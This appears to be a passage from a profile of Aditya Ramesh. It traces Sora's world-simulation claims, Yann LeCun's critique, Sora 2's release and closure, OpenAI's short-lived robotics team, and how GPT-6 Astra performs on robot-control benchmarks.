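The Sora team's most ambitious claim was that video could lead toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. On No Priors, the three leads argued that models like Sora are on the critical path to AGI because they come to hold whole environments within their parameters. Their example, according to InFancy.AI's summary of the episode, *Watch and Learn with Us*, was a scene of Tokyo in winter. To generate such a scene well, a model has to represent the people and objects in it and how they behave. The team hoped that people would eventually interact with these simulated worlds, and that robotics researchers could use them as a physics engine.

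In the other interview, Brooks said that GPT models understand a lot about the world, but that much of the information in it is not in text, so a model that never sees the world misses that information. He expected later systems built on Sora to be more helpful because they would understand their surroundings better.

Ramesh said the team saw "modeling reality as the first step to being able to transcend it." He was adding to an answer from Peebles about creative uses, such as a video in which the Colosseum gradually decays into an underwater coral reef. In that context, he seems to have meant that a model must learn how the real world looks and moves before it can produce convincing things that have never existed.

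He also saw a practical use in film. Someone with an idea for a movie may struggle to raise money because budgets are large and studios have to consider the risk. AI could help, he said, if it "drastically lowers the cost to go from idea to a finished video". The interviewer had asked about people who feared for their jobs. Ramesh acknowledged the anxiety and said OpenAI wanted to release the technology responsibly, but he did not say how cheaper production would affect film workers.

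Ramesh expected that generated video would eventually be indistinguishable from real footage. He said OpenAI wanted to release such abilities carefully, so that people on social media would know when a video might be fake. OpenAI had trained classifiers to recognize DALL-E 3's images, and the team was adapting them to video. He distinguished these classifiers from C2PA, a standard for attaching information about a file's origin to the file. A classifier examines the picture, so it can still work after someone has removed that information. But it recognizes only the output of OpenAI's own models, and Ramesh called it "a first step", not a complete solution.

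Asked whether the public would get Sora soon, he answered, "Not any time soon, I think." OpenAI first gave access to artists and to red teamers, outside experts who try to make a model produce harmful material. It planned to block prompts for extreme violence, sexual content or the likenesses of celebrities, and to check the frames of every video before showing it to the user. Sora launched in December, less than ten months after it was first announced. OpenAI's *Sora System Card*, which describes the safeguards for that release, still listed misuse of people's likenesses and misleading video among the new risks.

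### LeCun's objection

Yann LeCun, Ramesh's co-author at NYU and by then Meta's chief AI researcher, thought this was the wrong way to build a world simulator. He wrote that modeling the world for action by generating pixels is "wasteful and doomed to failure". The Decoder's *Meta's chief AI researcher says OpenAI's "world simulator" Sora is a dead end* sets out his reasons.

His argument starts from the problem of predicting an uncertain future. A language model can handle this easily because its vocabulary is finite, so it can give every possible next token a probability, but no model can list every possible next frame of a video. If a ball is equally likely to roll left or right, a network trained to minimize squared error with a single prediction does best by predicting the average of the two outcomes, a faint ball in both places.

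Even a model that avoided this problem would spend much of its capacity on details that don't matter for a decision. A robot crossing a yard needs to know where the tree is, but not where every leaf is. LeCun's alternative, V-JEPA, also learns from videos with parts hidden. It predicts an abstract representation of the missing part instead of its pixels, so it can leave out whatever is unpredictable or irrelevant.

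The blurring problem is less serious for a diffusion model than it first appears. Sora's network does learn an average, since the prediction that minimizes the training formula above is

$$f^*(x_t,t,c)=\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t,c]$$

or the mean of all the clean videos that could lie behind the noisy one. But the program uses each prediction only to take a small step. As the noise falls, fewer videos remain possible, and the average sharpens into one of them. A different starting noise can send the ball the other way. Sora also predicts compressed latents, not pixels, though these must keep enough detail for the decoder to rebuild the picture.

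The Sora team answered the charge of waste by pointing to scale. If object permanence appeared in a larger model without being designed in, then the model had learned something about objects from predicting all that detail. Peebles later accepted part of LeCun's premise. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*, a 2025 interview, he said that video holds less intelligence per bit than text, but that there is vastly more of it and he did not expect it to run out soon.

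Later evidence has weakened LeCun's prediction that generating pixels would fail. In *Video Generation Models in Robotics*, Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe video generators as high-fidelity models of the physical world that overcome many long-standing problems with conventional physics simulators. They report that these generators are widely used, including in robotics, the kind of use LeCun had said pixel generation would not serve.

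His point about waste has held up better. Ethan He, who led the development of xAI's video generator Grok Imagine, argues in Latent Space's *Why Video Agent models are next* that video models get their intelligence mainly from language models rather than from video. If so, a convincing clip is weaker evidence of what a model has learned from video. After OpenAI closed Sora in 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, called the model "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT reasoning models and said the company lacked the computing power to pursue both, The Decoder reported. Brockman described the choice as a matter of timing and acknowledged the risk of missing something important. The decision shows that video required a lot of OpenAI's computing power, but it doesn't show that V-JEPA's approach is better.

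### Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2 on September 30, 2025. In *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the company compared the first Sora to GPT-1 and suggested that Sora 2 might be video's equivalent of GPT-3.5, the generation of language model behind the original ChatGPT.

The main improvement OpenAI described in Sora 2 was in physics. Earlier models tended to distort reality to satisfy the prompt, so when a basketball player missed a shot, the ball might jump into the hoop. In Sora 2 the ball bounces off the backboard. This matters for a simulator because a robot that practiced in a world where every attempt succeeds would learn nothing about aiming. OpenAI also said that many of the model's remaining errors looked like mistakes by the person in the scene rather than failures of physics. As with the first Sora, it supported these claims with selected videos and published no test scores alongside them.

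Sora 2 could generate matching speech and sound effects, which the first model lacked, and could follow instructions across several shots while keeping the scene consistent. It could also use a short recording of a real person to put their appearance and voice into a video. OpenAI built an invitation-only social app around this feature, starting in the United States and Canada. Users could decide who could use their likeness and withdraw permission later, and teenagers had stricter limits.

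Critics thought the release of Sora 2 was careless. J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI was "putting the pedal to the floor without regard for harms" and that much of the trouble was foreseeable. The team defended the early release in the Sequoia interview, saying it gave society time to establish norms before more powerful versions arrived. In 2024, Ramesh had instead emphasized becoming more careful about release as generated video became harder to distinguish from real footage.

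OpenAI's credits for Sora 2 list Ramesh among 26 researchers and among six people under "Leadership". They give Peebles's area as "Sora", Connor Holmes's as "Systems", and Ramesh's as "Organization". OpenAI did not explain that last label, but it most likely means that Ramesh ran the wider group that included the Sora team, while Peebles ran the project.

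## What has Ramesh done since Sora closed, and what is his role now?

In March 2026, about six months after releasing Sora 2, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. It ended the product on April 26. Ramesh stayed at the company, where he was leading a research program called world simulation, which took in the Sora team and grew into OpenAI's robotics team. OpenAI dissolved that team in November.

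### Why OpenAI closed Sora

Brockman's account of the decision indicates that computing costs were the main reason for the closure. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* likewise describes the closure as part of a cull of "server-intensive" side projects, while xAI and Google were pressing ahead with video.

The image and video teams had been short of resources for some time. Criddle (2026) reported in *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development*, published in the Financial Times that February, that OpenAI researchers had to apply to top executives for computing "credits". People close to the company told her that researchers outside language modeling were often refused credits or received too few to test their ideas. The Sora and DALL-E teams felt neglected because their work seemed less relevant to ChatGPT. Altman had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT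 in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent tests.

Mark Chen disputed this account and said that OpenAI still devoted most of its computing power and investment to long-term, foundational research. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because OpenAI could spend heavily on long-term research and still give video a small share. Criddle's sources were anonymous, but the closure a few weeks later fits what they said.

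Bill Peebles, who led Sora, announced in April that he was leaving. In his farewell note, quoted by Peters in *OpenAI’s former Sora boss is leaving*, he thanked "Sam, Mark, Aditya and Jakub" for letting his team pursue ideas "off-the-beaten path from the company's mainline roadmap". The others he thanked alongside Ramesh are evidently Altman, Chen and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Peebles therefore counted Ramesh among the leaders who had protected Sora inside the company, which fits Ramesh's "Organization" credit on Sora 2.

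### The world simulation program

OpenAI has not said when the program began. Song (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* ("OpenAI dissolves its robotics team"), reports that Altman wrote on May 31, 2026, that Ramesh's world simulation research had developed into the robotics team over the past year, so the program probably existed by the middle of 2025. According to Altman, as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*, the program absorbed the Sora team after the video app closed. If Ramesh already oversaw that team in 2025, the move mainly changed what its members worked on.

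Video could help train robots. A robot needs a policy, a rule that picks its next action based on what its cameras show and what someone has asked it to do. One way to get a policy is to record people steering robots by remote control and train a network to imitate them, but these recordings are slow and expensive to make. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba later cited a shortage of robot data as one reason the company disbanded its first robotics team in 2020. Video is more plentiful, and it shows how objects slide, fall and break.

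A model that has learned this can help a robot if it also takes actions into account. Let $o_t$ be the camera's view at step $t$ and $a_t$ the robot's action. A world model then estimates

$$p(o_{t+1}\mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\;a_1,\dots,a_t)$$

or the probability of each possible next view. The robot can use the model to try out actions before it moves. Over $H$ steps, it looks for the sequence

$$a^*_{1:H}=\arg\max_{a_{1:H}}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[R(o_{H+1})\mid o_1,a_{1:H}\bigr]$$

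where $R$ scores how well the final view matches the goal. To pick up a mug, for example, the program might predict the results of reaching from the left and from the right, and reject whichever knocks the mug over. Errors accumulate in this kind of planning, because each predicted view becomes part of the basis for the next.

Sora could not do this because it generated video from captions and pictures, not from motor commands. Developers can adapt such a model by training it further on robot recordings that pair video with commands, or by adding a second network that works out which movements would produce a given video. According to Song, the robotics team's plan at the start of 2026 was to train a Sora-like model to develop physical intuition and then distill it into a robot policy, which means training another model, usually a smaller and faster one, to reproduce what the first has learned.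 OpenAI has published neither the method nor any results from Ramesh's program, so outsiders can't judge how far it got.

### OpenAI Robotics

In his May 31 post, Altman publicly introduced the team as OpenAI Robotics and invited applications for jobs in hardware, operations, systems and machine learning. The new staff would "program and manufacture robots that are useful for society" (quoted in Ticong, 2026, *Sam Altman Revives OpenAI’s Robotics Ambitions in Hiring Push*). OpenAI wanted the robots to help skilled workers build infrastructure in the near term, and in the long term it imagined "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need." Altman later confirmed that the company was developing a humanoid robot, which it hoped to demonstrate in 2027.

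In June 2026, Ramesh's title on X was VP Robotics, and he had a team that was meant to build machines. Two years earlier, he had talked about video models mostly as a tool for filmmakers and a step toward modeling reality.

Accounts disagree about when OpenAI returned to robotics, largely because they count from different events. In *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, a Fortune article, Shao (2026) says the company rebuilt a stand-alone team in 2024. That year it agreed to develop AI models for the humanoid robots of Figure, a startup, and began hiring robotics researchers again. In November 2024 it also hired Caitlin Kalinowski, who had worked on hardware at Apple and Meta, to run robotics and consumer hardware. The Decoder dates the rebuilding from January 2025, around the time OpenAI began advertising for specialists in sensors and mechanical design. Song counts from Altman's post, which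 makes the team 166 days old when it was disbanded.

The last figure is accurate for the public name but misleading about the work. In February 2025, the month Figure ended the partnership, OpenAI began building a laboratory in San Francisco to collect robot data. By January 2026 the laboratory had more than quadrupled in size and employed about 100 data collectors in three shifts, according to Phoenix Tech's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人* (2026) ("Just after offering salaries of 3.3 million yuan"), which draws on a Business Insider investigation.

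It is not clear how this operation related to Ramesh's research before 2026. Kalinowski resigned in March 2026 over OpenAI's work with the Pentagon, the same month the company gave up on Sora. Most likely, a hardware effort and a research program developed in parallel, and Ramesh came to lead both after Kalinowski left. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

### The end of the separate team

On November 13, 2026, Shao reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team, and the company confirmed the reorganization. The researchers moved to OpenAI's main research organization under Chen, and the applied robotics and hardware staff moved to its Applied organization, which reports to Brockman. OpenAI still had a booth reserved that week at CoRL, a robotics conference in Austin, but Shao found it empty.

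Michelle Fradin, an OpenAI employee, objected that the company had merged the team, not disbanded it. OpenAI engineer David Schnurr pointed to 15 open robotics jobs, though Zhong (2026), in *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* ("OpenAI reorganizes and dissolves its robotics team"), noted that OpenAI was advertising more than 800 jobs in all. Fradin had a point, since the work continued and OpenAI still intended to build general-purpose robots. But it divided the staff between two executives, so "merged" understates what happened to the team Ramesh had led.

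In explaining the reorganization, OpenAI told Fortune that at the start of the year its researchers had expected to make the most progress in robotics by building on models such as Sora, but that its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, had then proved able to control robots directly. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, took the reorganization as a sign that OpenAI saw robotics as "no longer a special problem".

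Money probably mattered too. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter and was preparing for a possible stock market listing in early 2027. But a plan to save money would not explain why it was still recruiting robotics staff on a large scale in September, with base salaries of up to $500,000. The company may have changed course so soon afterward because a model released that month surprised it.

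### How well GPT-6 Astra controls robots

OpenAI released Astra on September 3. The following week, Thijs Simonian, an OpenAI robotics employee, connected it to a cheap robot arm and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) called the result after five iterations "astonishingly good".

Nvidia researchers published a more systematic test, *Astranomy*, on October 14. The robotics paper *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How* (2026) attributes it to J. X. Yang, A. Khetan and S. Zhang. The researchers tested whether Astra could handle objects in simulation without extra training as a robot policy. Their benchmark, RoboLab-120, has 120 tasks described in ordinary language, such as choosing the right object, stacking things or turning them around.

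Astra had three roles in the study, according to Huxiu's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) ("In 2027, it won't be frontier AI unless general models control robots"). It chose the robot's movements directly, worked as an agent through OpenAI's Codex software, which gave it tools and a continuous record of its actions, or supervised a specialized robot model. The table compares the success rates for the first two roles with that of the best specialized policy on the benchmark's leaderboard.

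| System | Success rate on RoboLab-120 |
|---|---|
| Astra as an agent through Codex | 74.8% |
| Astra choosing movements directly | 66.3% |
| Lakeside, a specialized policy | 51.0% |

As an agent, Astra did about as well with vague instructions as with standard ones, which would be useful in a home.

The size of Astra's lead depends on the set-up. In a separate evaluation on the same benchmark, *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), Astra succeeded 57.1% of the time with a standard budget, only six points above Lakeside, and 69.2% with ten times that budget. But Astra had no special training for the task, unlike the specialized models, which were built solely for it.

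The same evaluation compared Astra, a general model, with nine specialized models of two kinds. Vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements, and the best of them reached 28.0%. World action models also predict how the scene will change, which is closer to the idea behind Ramesh's program. With the standard budget, Astra beat all nine, though a result on one benchmark doesn't show that either approach had failed.

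Success in simulation is also a long way from a working robot, partly because the model responds slowly. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) reports that Astra completed 737 of 800 attempts at tasks that require memory, or 92.1%, against 60.8% for the best entry on that benchmark's leaderboard. But it took a median of 14 seconds to generate each response, and 77 seconds at worst. A simulator can pause for that long, but a real robot would have less than half a second to catch a glass that slips off a table.

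Astra also struggles with precision. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), it averaged only 22.48% success across 42 tasks on a different benchmark, RoboDojo. That was still higher than all 40 public policies in the comparison, so the low score reflects the state of robotics as much as Astra's own limits. Astra had particular trouble with exact placement and coordinated movements, and the researchers halted their trials on a real robot because its actions were unsafe.

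Running such a large model is also expensive, and a robot that depends on a distant data center stops working properly when its connection fails. O’Shei (2026) raises this problem in *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains* and cites Russ Tedrake of MIT, who says that robotics companies working in factories gather data there that general datasets can't reproduce. Faster models may remove the delay, but Tedrake's point would still apply. It is also a reason for OpenAI to keep collecting robot data even without a separate robotics team.

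### Ramesh's position now

Ramesh's current role is not publicly known. His last public title was VP Robotics, from June 2026, but that team no longer exists. There is no report that he has left OpenAI. As a researcher, he would most naturally have moved to the organization under Chen, his co-author on DALL-E 2, but he may instead have followed the hardware side of robotics, which went to Brockman.

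The Information reported in October 2026 that OpenAI planned to revive Sora, but no public source connects Ramesh with the plan. The article's keywords include Peebles, who had left six months earlier, and the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, but not Ramesh.
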